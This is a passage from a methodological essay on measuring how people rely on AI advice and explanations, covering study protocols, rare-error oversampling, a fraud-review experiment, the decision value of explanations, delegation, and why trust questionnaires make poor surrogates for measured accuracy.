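Finally, the analysis has to treat both the participants and the cases as samples. When one person gives many answers, counting each answer as independent exaggerates the evidence, as it did in the fat-content experiment. Researchers more often forget that the cases are a sample too. Suppose an explanation's effect on the share of people who catch an error varies across errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If everyone sees the same four errors, the choice of errors alone gives the average effect a standard error of ten points, and recruiting more people will not reduce it. With 25 errors, it would be four points.

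### Should users answer before they see the advice?

Many researchers use a two-step protocol because they need participants' initial answers to calculate switch rates, RAIR and RSR. But committing to an answer can change how people treat the advice, so the protocol may alter the behaviour it measures.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two protocols with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each dog. An AI system that the company was considering using flagged the findings it predicted and gave a confidence figure for each. Eleven radiologists saw this advice from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

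| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

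Radiologists in the one-step group followed the system slightly more (p = .04, one-sided). They seem to have done better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, but the standard errors are too large to be sure. Radiologists in the two-step group hardly used the advice, revising only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the system's.

The two groups took about the same time, but the two-step group gave lower ratings for how much the AI had sped up their work (2.5 out of 7, against 4.2). Fogliato and colleagues were surprised that the second step did not slow people down, but they note that times varied so much between radiologists that a larger sample would be needed.

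Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure in this experiment. Only 91 of the 1,320 findings were present, according to the majority of a panel of radiologists, so someone who marked every finding as absent would have been right 93% of the time. They would have been more accurate than either group while missing every problem the dogs had. For tasks like this, researchers need to report misses and false alarms separately.

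The experiment doesn't settle which protocol is better. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement, and they chose X-rays on which experts disagreed. Their statistical tests accounted for differences between radiologists but not for the choice of X-rays. Results from other studies are also mixed. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in the ingredient-replacement experiment, but the two-step protocol increased it in the student dropout experiment. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) had people check a claim by following the same series of steps as the AI system. This did not improve team performance overall, but it helped when the advice was misleading.

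Researchers should therefore use the protocol that the finished product will use. If a hospital plans to show diagnoses alongside the images, a two-step experiment may underestimate or overestimate how often doctors will follow wrong advice. Other additions to the procedure can also distort this estimate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) sensibly required participants to select the features that the AI had highlighted, to make sure they read its explanation. Users outside the laboratory may not read explanations so carefully.

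A team's first answer, given before it sees the AI's suggestions, is also a poor substitute for a group that works without AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the quiz teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. But the first answers earned no points, and the players knew that they were about to see two AI suggestions. About half of the time, they had no first answer or weren't confident in the one they had. A team playing for points without AI might have done better than 43%, so the gap may overstate how much the AI helped.

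A one-step experiment can still provide evidence about switching if it includes an unaided group, and *Beyond AI advice* describes how to estimate it. Suppose that 40% of unaided dermatologists disagree with the system about an image, but only 10% of those who saw its advice do. Apparently, 30 of every 40 people who would have disagreed accepted the advice, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. The method gives an average for each case and can't show which people changed their minds.

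### When the system is rarely wrong

Suppose a system's advice is wrong in 2% of cases and each participant sees 50 cases. Participants will see one error on average, and 36% will see none. Most participants will therefore provide very little evidence on whether an explanation helps people catch errors.

Even a large improvement in catching errors has little effect on accuracy when errors are so rare. If an explanation raises the share of errors that users catch from 40% to 60%, accuracy rises by only 0.4 percentage points in a two-way choice. If the explanation also makes users wrongly override another 0.5% of right advice, they lose more than they gain:

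$$0.02 \times 20 - 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.40 - 0.49 = -0.09 \text{ points}.$$

When almost all of an AI's advice is right, most overrides can easily be mistakes, because people have so many opportunities to override correct advice. This can also happen when the advice is less accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

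A gain of 0.4 points is also very hard to detect. By the usual formula, a study needs about 95 errors per group, or 95 users if each sees one error, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. But if users also override 5% of right advice, detecting the resulting gain in overall accuracy would take about 54,000 decisions per group, or nearly 1,100 users. Both estimates are optimistic because they treat one user's decisions as independent.

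Researchers usually solve this by oversampling errors, that is, including more than users would meet in practice. If they put ten errors among the 50 cases, each user provides ten times as much evidence about the catch rate. However, this makes the raw accuracy scores misleading. With the same changes in behaviour as above, accuracy would rise by 3.6 points in the experiment (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 0.5), even though the explanation would slightly reduce it in practice.

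To correct for this, researchers can reweight the results by how common right and wrong advice are in practice:

$$\text{accuracy in practice} = 0.98 \times \text{accuracy on right advice} + 0.02 \times \text{accuracy on wrong advice}.$$

If they also oversampled difficult cases, or mistakes that the system made with high confidence, they need separate weights for these.

Reweighting leaves two problems. First, oversampling wrong advice helps to measure the catch rate, but it doesn't help to detect a small rise in wrong overrides, which could cancel the benefit of catching more errors. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% would take about 31,000 pieces of correct advice per group. Researchers who can't collect that many should at least report how large a rise they can rule out.

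Reweighting also assumes that the error rate doesn't affect how people behave, but it probably does. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a mock AI model. As the model became more accurate, people more often accepted boxes drawn around the wrong letter. A user who sees ten errors in 50 cases during an experiment has good reason to check the advice carefully. In practice, she might see one error in a day's work, and she might not read an explanation that helped her in the experiment.

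Research on visual search shows a similar effect when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when a hundredth did. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 40% when a tenth did. That difference is almost as large as the improvement in my 40%-to-60% example, and it came only from changing how common the targets were. These experiments varied how often targets appeared, not how often an AI made errors, but oversampling diseased patients in a medical study would have this effect too.

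Researchers can reduce the problem by adding a few known errors to users' ordinary work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers slipped extra cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, raising the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong, and they missed more cancers than they did in a laboratory session where cancers were common. A study of AI advice could add old cases that the system is known to have misjudged and whose patients have already been treated. If that isn't feasible, researchers can run the experiment at two or three error rates and see whether the effect of the explanations changes.

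### Fraud review under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested whether a more realistic design would change the conclusion of an earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). In that earlier study, three professional fraud analysts reviewed online orders with help from an AI system. Half of the orders were fraudulent, and the researchers measured accuracy, misses, false alarms and time. They concluded that explanations significantly improved accuracy.

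The new study used the same three analysts and the same company's system, which automatically approves orders with low risk scores and declines those with high scores, so analysts mostly see the uncertain ones. The researchers kept the real fraud rate of about 15%, let analysts pass suspicious orders to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and showed 500 orders in each condition.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of the revenue lost to mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the values they chose, approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a loss of $300, because fraud brings penalties and attracts more fraud. Rejecting a legitimate $100 order counts as a loss of only $80, because some customers will pay another way and most will come back.

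Three of the conditions used common explanation methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) to list the six details of an order that most influenced its score. Two others were placebos, which listed random details or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

| | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 | 77% | 49% |
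| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82% | 49% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 82% | 38% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 81% | 41% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83% | 39% |
| Score and random details | 9.0% | 56 | 83% | 39% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 81% | 30% |

The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not appreciably reduce the revenue lost, because they still caught only half of the fraud. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per order, so an analyst could review about 70 orders an hour with the score alone and 53 with TreeSHAP. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, although neither difference from the score alone was significant.

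The analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with the real explanations than with the score alone (p < .001), though their decisions were no better. The placebos did not raise confidence, so these experts, unlike the people in the nutrition-app experiment, could apparently tell that the listed details were useless.

The study changed the fraud rate, the measure, the analysts' options and the number of orders all at once, so it doesn't quite show that realism made the benefit of explanations disappear. The new revenue measure can't fully explain the different result, since explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either. The earlier gain may also have been due to chance.

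The realistic fraud rate also made the results less precise. With 500 orders per condition, analysts saw only about 75 frauds in each, compared with 250 if half the orders had been fraudulent. The share of fraud they caught was about ten percentage points lower with explanations than with the score alone. That would be a serious loss if real, but with so few frauds it could easily be chance. The study therefore found no good evidence that these explanations help in this job, and it leaves open whether they did harm.

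The order of the conditions is another weakness. All three analysts worked first without the score, then with it, and then with each explanation method in turn, so practice may account for some of the speed-up that seemed to come from the score. Practice can't explain why they then became slower with explanations, although they might have got used to TreeSHAP, which came first, if they had used it for longer. With only three analysts, the results may not apply to other companies, even though no other analysts were available at this company.

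### Could an explanation help with this decision at all?

When a study finds no benefit from explanations, the explanations may have been bad, or the decision may have left little for any explanation to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should specify the decision before testing the explanation, so that they can tell which is the case. This requires listing the possible actions, the possible facts about the case, how likely each fact is, and how good each action would be given each fact. For a biopsy, the actions are to do one or not, and the relevant fact is whether the patient has the disease.

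They then define three values. The theoretic value is how much better the best possible results are when using the details of each case than when using only how common each outcome is. The human-complementary value is how much someone using those details could improve on users' current decisions. The behavioural value is how much users' decisions improve when researchers give them the explanation.

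Suppose that half of 100 skin images show melanomas. Someone who knew only this could get 50 right, and someone who used the images perfectly could get 92, so the theoretic value is the difference, 42. If dermatologists with AI advice but no explanations get 85 right, the human-complementary value is the remaining seven points. If explanations raise their score to 87, the behavioural value is two. A study that reported only the two-point gain would make the explanations look weak, although they provided more than a quarter of the possible gain.

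The earlier framework for measuring reliance assumed that an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational user. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation calculated from the case and the prediction. The proof doesn't cover explanations that add new information, such as a document a language model found on the web.

Researchers reanalysed two of the experiments described earlier. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, almost none of the explanations contained useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected, so it isn't surprising that they helped little. The researchers say their method would have predicted this, but they applied it after the results were known.

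In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people judged poorly on their own, so they had much more room to improve. Highlighting words raised their accuracy by ten points (confidence interval 7 to 13). But highlighting random words raised it by seven points (3 to 10), so much of the gain may not have come from the explanation's content.

The method depends on the scores researchers give each outcome. In the paper's biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping the biopsy scores the same intermediate amount in both cases. Leaving a sick patient untreated therefore counts as no worse than leaving a healthy one alone, which few doctors would accept. Different scores could make the same explanation more or less valuable. I think this is a reason to state the scores openly, since even a study that reports plain accuracy uses scores that treat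 all mistakes as equally bad.

Readers of Hullman's blog post about the paper, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, raised a more basic objection, that explanations can be valuable even if decisions don't improve. One reader pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a system she can't question. Another imagined a loan officer who learns that the system rejected an applicant because being transgender made their job less secure, and approves the loan anyway. By the original scores this is a worse decision, but the explanation has revealed that the scores left out something important. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision wrongly. The readers' examples are good reasons to provide explanations, but they don't support the claim that explanations improve team performance.

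### When the system acts and the user delegates

In all of these designs, the user sees the advice before deciding. With systems that act on their own, the user may have to decide beforehand whether to let the system act. She can't accept or reject an answer she hasn't seen, so RAIR, RSR and overreliance on individual pieces of advice no longer apply.

*AI, Take the Wheel* covers both situations. In one part of each game, a moderator read a question whose clues got gradually easier, and any player could interrupt with an answer. The AI teammates could do this without asking anyone. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost points and was barred from the question. Between questions, the humans could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. In the other part, the humans gave their own answer, saw the suggestions of both AI systems, and chose a final answer. Muted systems' suggestions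 were still shown, so a team could stop a system from interrupting and still consider its advice.

To judge the muting decisions, the researchers estimated how many points each team would have scored if it had muted its AI teammates earlier, later or not at all. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting than they would have by leaving the AI teammates active. Together they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73% of the muting decisions came after the best moment, by which time the AI might already have lost them points. The ninth team muted too aggressively and lost the benefit of the AI's right answers.

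These estimates cannot show whether a human would have got a question right if an AI teammate had not interrupted early with a wrong answer. A controlled experiment could close this gap by switching the system on or off at random for some questions, which would provide results for a system that always acts and one that never does.

The study also can't show whether explanations improved the teams' answers. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, but the researchers did not assign explanations at random. Systems that cited clues may have been right more often or had easier questions. Explanations that come with an answer also don't help a user decide whether to delegate the next question. To decide that, the user needs to know how the system has done on similar questions, so a study of delegation should vary what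 users know about the system's record.

If users have to approve each action before the system carries it out, researchers can again use the usual measures and count how many wrong actions users approve and how many right ones they block. They should also measure the time users spend on approvals, because most of a good system's actions will be right, and checking them may take much of the time the system was supposed to save.

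### A checklist for published claims

- Did a randomly assigned group get the same advice without explanations? If the claim is that the team beats its members, does the paper give results for the person alone and the system alone?
- Did the intended users make the real decision, with the system's real mistakes?
- Does the paper report results separately for right and wrong advice?
- How often was the advice wrong in the study, and how often is it wrong in practice? Does the benefit survive reweighting?
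- How many different errors did participants see, and does the analysis allow for the choice of cases as well as people?
- Did the researchers choose the main measure in advance, and does it reflect the costs of different mistakes and of users' time?
- Did participants see the advice at the same point in their work as real users will?

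## Could a questionnaire ever stand in for measured performance?

Even if questionnaires alone cannot establish whether explanations improve team performance, their ratings carry some information about it. In the fat-content experiment, trust and accuracy were both higher with explanations than without them. Trust ratings also rise when a system becomes more reliable.

The evidence supports the weaker claim, because people sometimes rated designs higher even though they caught fewer errors when using them. This leaves open whether a questionnaire could replace measured performance if researchers first showed that it predicts performance. Medical researchers have long faced a similar question, because they often want to replace an outcome that takes years to observe with one they can measure in months.

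### What medicine requires of a substitute

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed reserving the term for measures that give a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome. In plain words, he set two main conditions:

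- The surrogate must predict the outcome. Patients with higher blood pressure must get heart disease more often.
- Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment she received must tell us nothing more about her outcome. Two patients with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of heart disease, whichever drug they took.

The second condition fails if a treatment also affects the outcome by another route, such as when a drug lowers blood pressure but damages the heart. Whether a measure is a good surrogate therefore depends on the treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure might work for comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for cholesterol drugs.

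For trust to meet these conditions, users who trust the AI more would have to be more accurate. Users with equal trust would also have to be equally accurate on average, whether or not they saw explanations, so explanations could affect accuracy only by changing trust.

But designers want explanations to help in another way, by exposing particular mistakes. In the maze experiment, people could reject a path because it went through a wall, whatever they thought of the system overall. A general trust rating is therefore an especially poor way to judge explanations that work as intended.

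### How trust can rise while accuracy falls

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and VanderWeele (2013) warns of such paradoxical situations in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts a well-known example in which drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, but increased the risk of cardiac death. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two such drugs in patients who had had heart attacks. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

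The same thing could happen with trust. Suppose that four dermatologists diagnose the 100 images from the earlier example. As before, each dermatologist and the AI system are both right on 58 images and disagree on 34, of which the system is right on 22 and the dermatologist on 12. Two of the dermatologists see explanations and two don't. To make the example as favorable to the questionnaire as possible, suppose that a dermatologist's trust on a five-point scale is exactly 1 plus a tenth of the number of times she switches to the system's answer.

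If she switches *s* times in total and *w* of those switches give up a right answer, the other *s* − *w* correct a wrong one. She also keeps 12 − *w* of the right answers that the system disputes. Her score is

$$58 + (s - w) + (12 - w) = 70 + s - 2w.$$

| | Trust (1–5) | Switches | Wrong answers corrected (of 22) | Right answers kept (of 12) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations, user 1 | 2.5 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 83 |
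| No explanations, user 2 | 2.9 | 19 | 18 | 11 | 87 |
| Explanations, user 3 | 3.8 | 28 | 18 | 2 | 78 |
| Explanations, user 4 | 4.2 | 32 | 22 | 2 | 82 |

Users 1 and 2 work without explanations, and Users 3 and 4 work with them. Within each pair, the more trusting user scores four points higher. But the pair with explanations has higher average trust (4.0 against 2.7) and a lower average score (80 against 85). Explanations lead to four more corrections on average, but the users who see them each give up ten right answers instead of one.

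A researcher who tested only people without explanations would find a perfect correlation between trust and accuracy. If she then tested the explanations with only a questionnaire, she would wrongly conclude that they had improved decisions. Prentice's second condition fails here because trust doesn't determine the score. By the formulas, someone who switched 20 times would score 88 without explanations and 70 with them, although trust would be 3.0 in both cases.

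*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) gives a medical example of the same problem. Adenomas are bowel growths, some of which can turn into cancer. If a drug mainly prevents harmless adenomas, patients could have fewer adenomas but just as many cancers, or even more. Counting adenomas mixes dangerous growths with harmless ones, much as a trust score that follows switching mixes mistakes with corrections.

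The dermatology example is extreme, because explanations double the share of wrong advice that people accept, from 45% to 90%, whereas the largest increase in the loan experiment was from 70% to 93%. But the example also makes the questionnaire look more useful than it was in the loan experiment, where people's trust was almost unrelated to whether they resolved disagreements correctly, and so barely met even Prentice's first condition.

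### Why a correlation between users isn't enough

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* how a surrogate can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments work. One reason is that a treatment can affect the outcome directly rather than through the surrogate, as an explanation does when it exposes a mistake.

Something else may also influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Healthier patients tend to do well on both, which creates a correlation even if improving the surrogate does nothing for survival. Similarly, people who read carefully might understand a system better, trust it more and make fewer mistakes. A friendlier explanation could raise trust without making anyone read more carefully. Trust ratings also depend on what people are like before they use the system. When He and colleagues had participants check claims step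 by step, their trust in the AI system was strongly correlated with their general propensity to trust.

Doctors may also act on the surrogate. If a patient's tumour responds poorly to a drug, they may treat her more aggressively, so that she survives as long as patients who responded well. Users can similarly compensate by checking the advice of a system they distrust. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people with less trust said they used the underlying evidence more. A design that lowers trust could therefore leave accuracy unchanged or improve it.

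### What validation would take

Because of these problems, Buyse and colleagues require evidence at two levels. Patients with better surrogate results must have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate more must also improve the outcome more. The second kind of evidence has to come from several randomized trials that each measure the treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the outcome.

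They describe two surrogates for breast cancer that performed very differently on this test. One was whether any cancer remained after drug treatment given before surgery. Patients with none left had less than half the hazard of events such as recurrence or death, compared with patients who had some left. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, treatments' effects on this measure explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on event-free survival (confidence interval 0% to 25%).

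The other surrogate was disease-free survival in patients with one type of breast cancer, measured as the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, a treatment's effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival (67% to 100%), after the researchers excluded one outlying trial.

Researchers could validate a trust questionnaire in the same way. In each of many experiments, they would randomly assign people to see advice with or without explanations, then calculate the effect on average trust (Δ*T*) and the effect on accuracy (Δ*A*). They would then fit a line across the experiments:

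$$\Delta A_i = a + b\,\Delta T_i + \text{error}_i$$

Here *i* stands for one experiment. The questionnaire would be a promising surrogate if the line closely predicted the effect on accuracy, including in experiments the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

Buçinca and colleagues' studies provide three comparisons of this kind. Adding explanations raised trust by 0.39 points on a five-point scale and accuracy by six percentage points. Replacing example photographs with ingredient lists raised trust by 0.24 points and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Replacing simple explanations with cognitive forcing lowered trust by 0.19 points and raised accuracy by one percentage point. Trust and accuracy moved in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in two, though the one-point changes in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Three comparisons from two food tasks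 are too few to fit a useful line relating trust to accuracy.

Small experiments also measure effects on accuracy imprecisely. With 80 people per group and 20 decisions each, the standard error would be about two percentage points. If the true effects of different explanations had a standard deviation of three points, noise would account for about 30% of the variance in the measured effects, and even a perfect surrogate could explain only the remaining 70%. Researchers would therefore need large experiments, a statistical correction for noise, or both.

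A validated questionnaire might also stop predicting performance when the type of explanation changes. In medicine, *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* contrasts statins, which lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease, with combined hormone replacement therapy, which also lowers cholesterol but increases heart disease. Likewise, a questionnaire that predicted performance when the AI explained its answers by highlighting words could fail when a chatbot argues for its answers.

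Surrogates can also worsen as circumstances change. For advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, explaining 98% of the variation in treatment effects across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues point to the growing number of effective treatments available to patients after progression. AI systems and their users change faster than cancer treatments, so a questionnaire would need regular revalidation.

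### Has anyone tried it?

A limited search of recent papers found no validation of this kind for explanations, though one may exist. The closest study was *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), in which 241 people played games with several types of AI agent. After each block of four games, they rated the agent's performance and teamwork. The agents with some of the highest teamwork ratings also did well on objective measures.

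This is further evidence that ratings carry some information. But the agents themselves played differently, and people could notice that. Validating a questionnaire for explanations is harder, because the advice stays the same and only the reasons shown with it change.

Some of the necessary data may already exist. Raees and Papangelis list the measures used in the studies they reviewed. Nine papers asked people about trust, and seven of those also measured accuracy or the AI system's effect on it. Five of the seven used a trust-in-automation questionnaire and reported agreement and switching. These are too few papers to validate a surrogate, but if more researchers used the same scale and published effects on both trust and performance, the results could eventually be combined.

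It is less clear that validating a questionnaire would be worth the effort. In the breast-cancer trials, it took about six years for a fifth of patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so the surrogate could save researchers several years. In most experiments on explanations, participants have already made decisions about cases with known answers, and scoring those decisions takes almost no extra time. A questionnaire would save much more time after a hospital has installed a system, when the right diagnosis may take months to arrive. But researchers would have to validate it under those conditions, which would mean waiting for the diagnoses at least once.

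### What questionnaires are good for

Asking people about trust is still useful. Scharowski and colleagues argue that questionnaires are the appropriate measure for studying trust itself, because trust is an attitude and nobody can observe it directly. Records of behaviour can't replace them, because a dermatologist who is short of time may accept advice from a system she doesn't trust.

Trust may also affect whether people use a system at all. Suppose one system raises accuracy by five points when dermatologists use it, but they use it for only 20% of images. Another raises accuracy by three points, and they use it for 80%. Averaged over all images, the gains are 1 point and 2.4 points, so the second system improves accuracy more overall. A laboratory study in which everyone has to look at the advice would miss this effect of how often people use each system.

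There is little evidence on whether trust predicts voluntary use. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people classify five mushrooms as edible or poisonous, with a chart showing how much each feature had influenced an AI model's prediction. About half of them could change the features and watch the prediction change. Participants then rated their trust and classified 20 more mushrooms without seeing any predictions, choosing each time whether to answer themselves or let the model answer. They gained 15 points for a right answer and lost either 10 or 25 for a wrong one.

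People delegated only 35% of the decisions to the model, although it was wrong on about 20% of those and they were wrong on about 45% of the ones they made themselves. With the larger penalty, those error rates imply an average gain of about seven points per delegated mushroom and an average loss of about three points per mushroom that people classified themselves. Neither the size of the penalty nor the interactive chart significantly changed how often people delegated.

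Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that reported trust and actual delegation differ substantially. That seems right, but trust could still predict delegation. People can have a fairly good opinion of a model and prefer their own judgement, while those who trust it most may delegate more than others. The researchers collected the data needed to test whether people who reported more trust before the 20 mushrooms went on to delegate more of them, but they do not report that test.

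They did test the reverse relationship, and found that how often people delegated was significantly related to the trust they reported afterwards (p = .035), but it explained only about 1% of the variance that the other factors did not. By then, participants had also received feedback after every decision, and more of them leaned towards trusting the model. A trust rating taken before people use a system may therefore be a poor guide to their opinion a few weeks later.

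The experiment was also a short game involving mushrooms, which most participants knew little about. A hospital can't predict from it whether its dermatologists will still be using a system in six months. A survey before the purchase might reveal objections that the hospital could address, but usage logs would be better evidence of adoption.

Questionnaires are also good for measuring workload, because logs show how long a decision took but not how tiring or stressful it was. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment on AI agents that make a plan and then carry it out. The experiment measured the accuracy of the results and had users rate their cognitive load. In one workload item, people rate their own performance from "perfect" to "failure". That rating describes how the work felt, not how good the results were.

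Questionnaires can also show whether people find a system acceptable, which accuracy doesn't measure. The law students in the bail experiment objected to a model that used race and gender, and higher accuracy would not have resolved that objection. Their approval depended on the content of the explanations, though, so a high acceptability rating means little if people have been misled about how the system works.

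Finally, asking people can suggest why they behaved as they did. Suppose dermatologists reject a fifth of a system's correct diagnoses. If they say they doubt the system, the hospital could show them how often it has been right. If they say they trust it but are confident in themselves, feedback on their own mistakes might help more. These answers need checking, because people can be wrong about their own behaviour, as many of the students who thought aloud in the fat-content study were.

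### Reporting ratings and decisions together

*Beyond Predictions* (2025) used a helpful set of measures in an experiment where people predicted incomes with AI help. The researchers recorded accuracy and how often people followed the advice when the AI was right, when it was wrong and overconfident, and when it was wrong with suitably low confidence. Afterwards, participants rated four statements from 0 to 100, including "The AI knows its own limitations". Such a rating is much more informative alongside a record of how often people followed the AI when it was confidently wrong. However, the paper calls following advice a proxy for trust, which blurs the distinction between the two that its separate measures would otherwise make clear.

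Researchers can also ask about trust in a way that lets them check the responses. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, users said whether they trusted the agent at the planning stage and again at the execution stage, and the researchers compared these responses with how good the plan was and whether the execution was right. This is closer to measuring whether users can tell good output from bad than a single rating at the end of the session. But it requires knowing the right answers to the tasks, so researchers still have to do the work of measuring performance.

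For the four dermatologists, a short table would be enough to prevent the wrong conclusion:

| Average | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Right advice accepted | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 45% | 90% |
| Final answers right | 85% | 80% |

(These rates assume that the dermatologists keep every answer on which the system agrees with them.)

The four rows together show that the dermatologists liked the system better but made worse decisions with it. Reporting only the first row would make the explanations look like a success. A real paper should give confidence intervals for each difference and say when participants rated their trust, since their ratings may change with experience. It should also report the correlation between trust and accuracy separately for each group, because pooling the groups can hide the pattern. Here, trust and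 accuracy correlate at −.56 across all four dermatologists, but at +1 within each pair.
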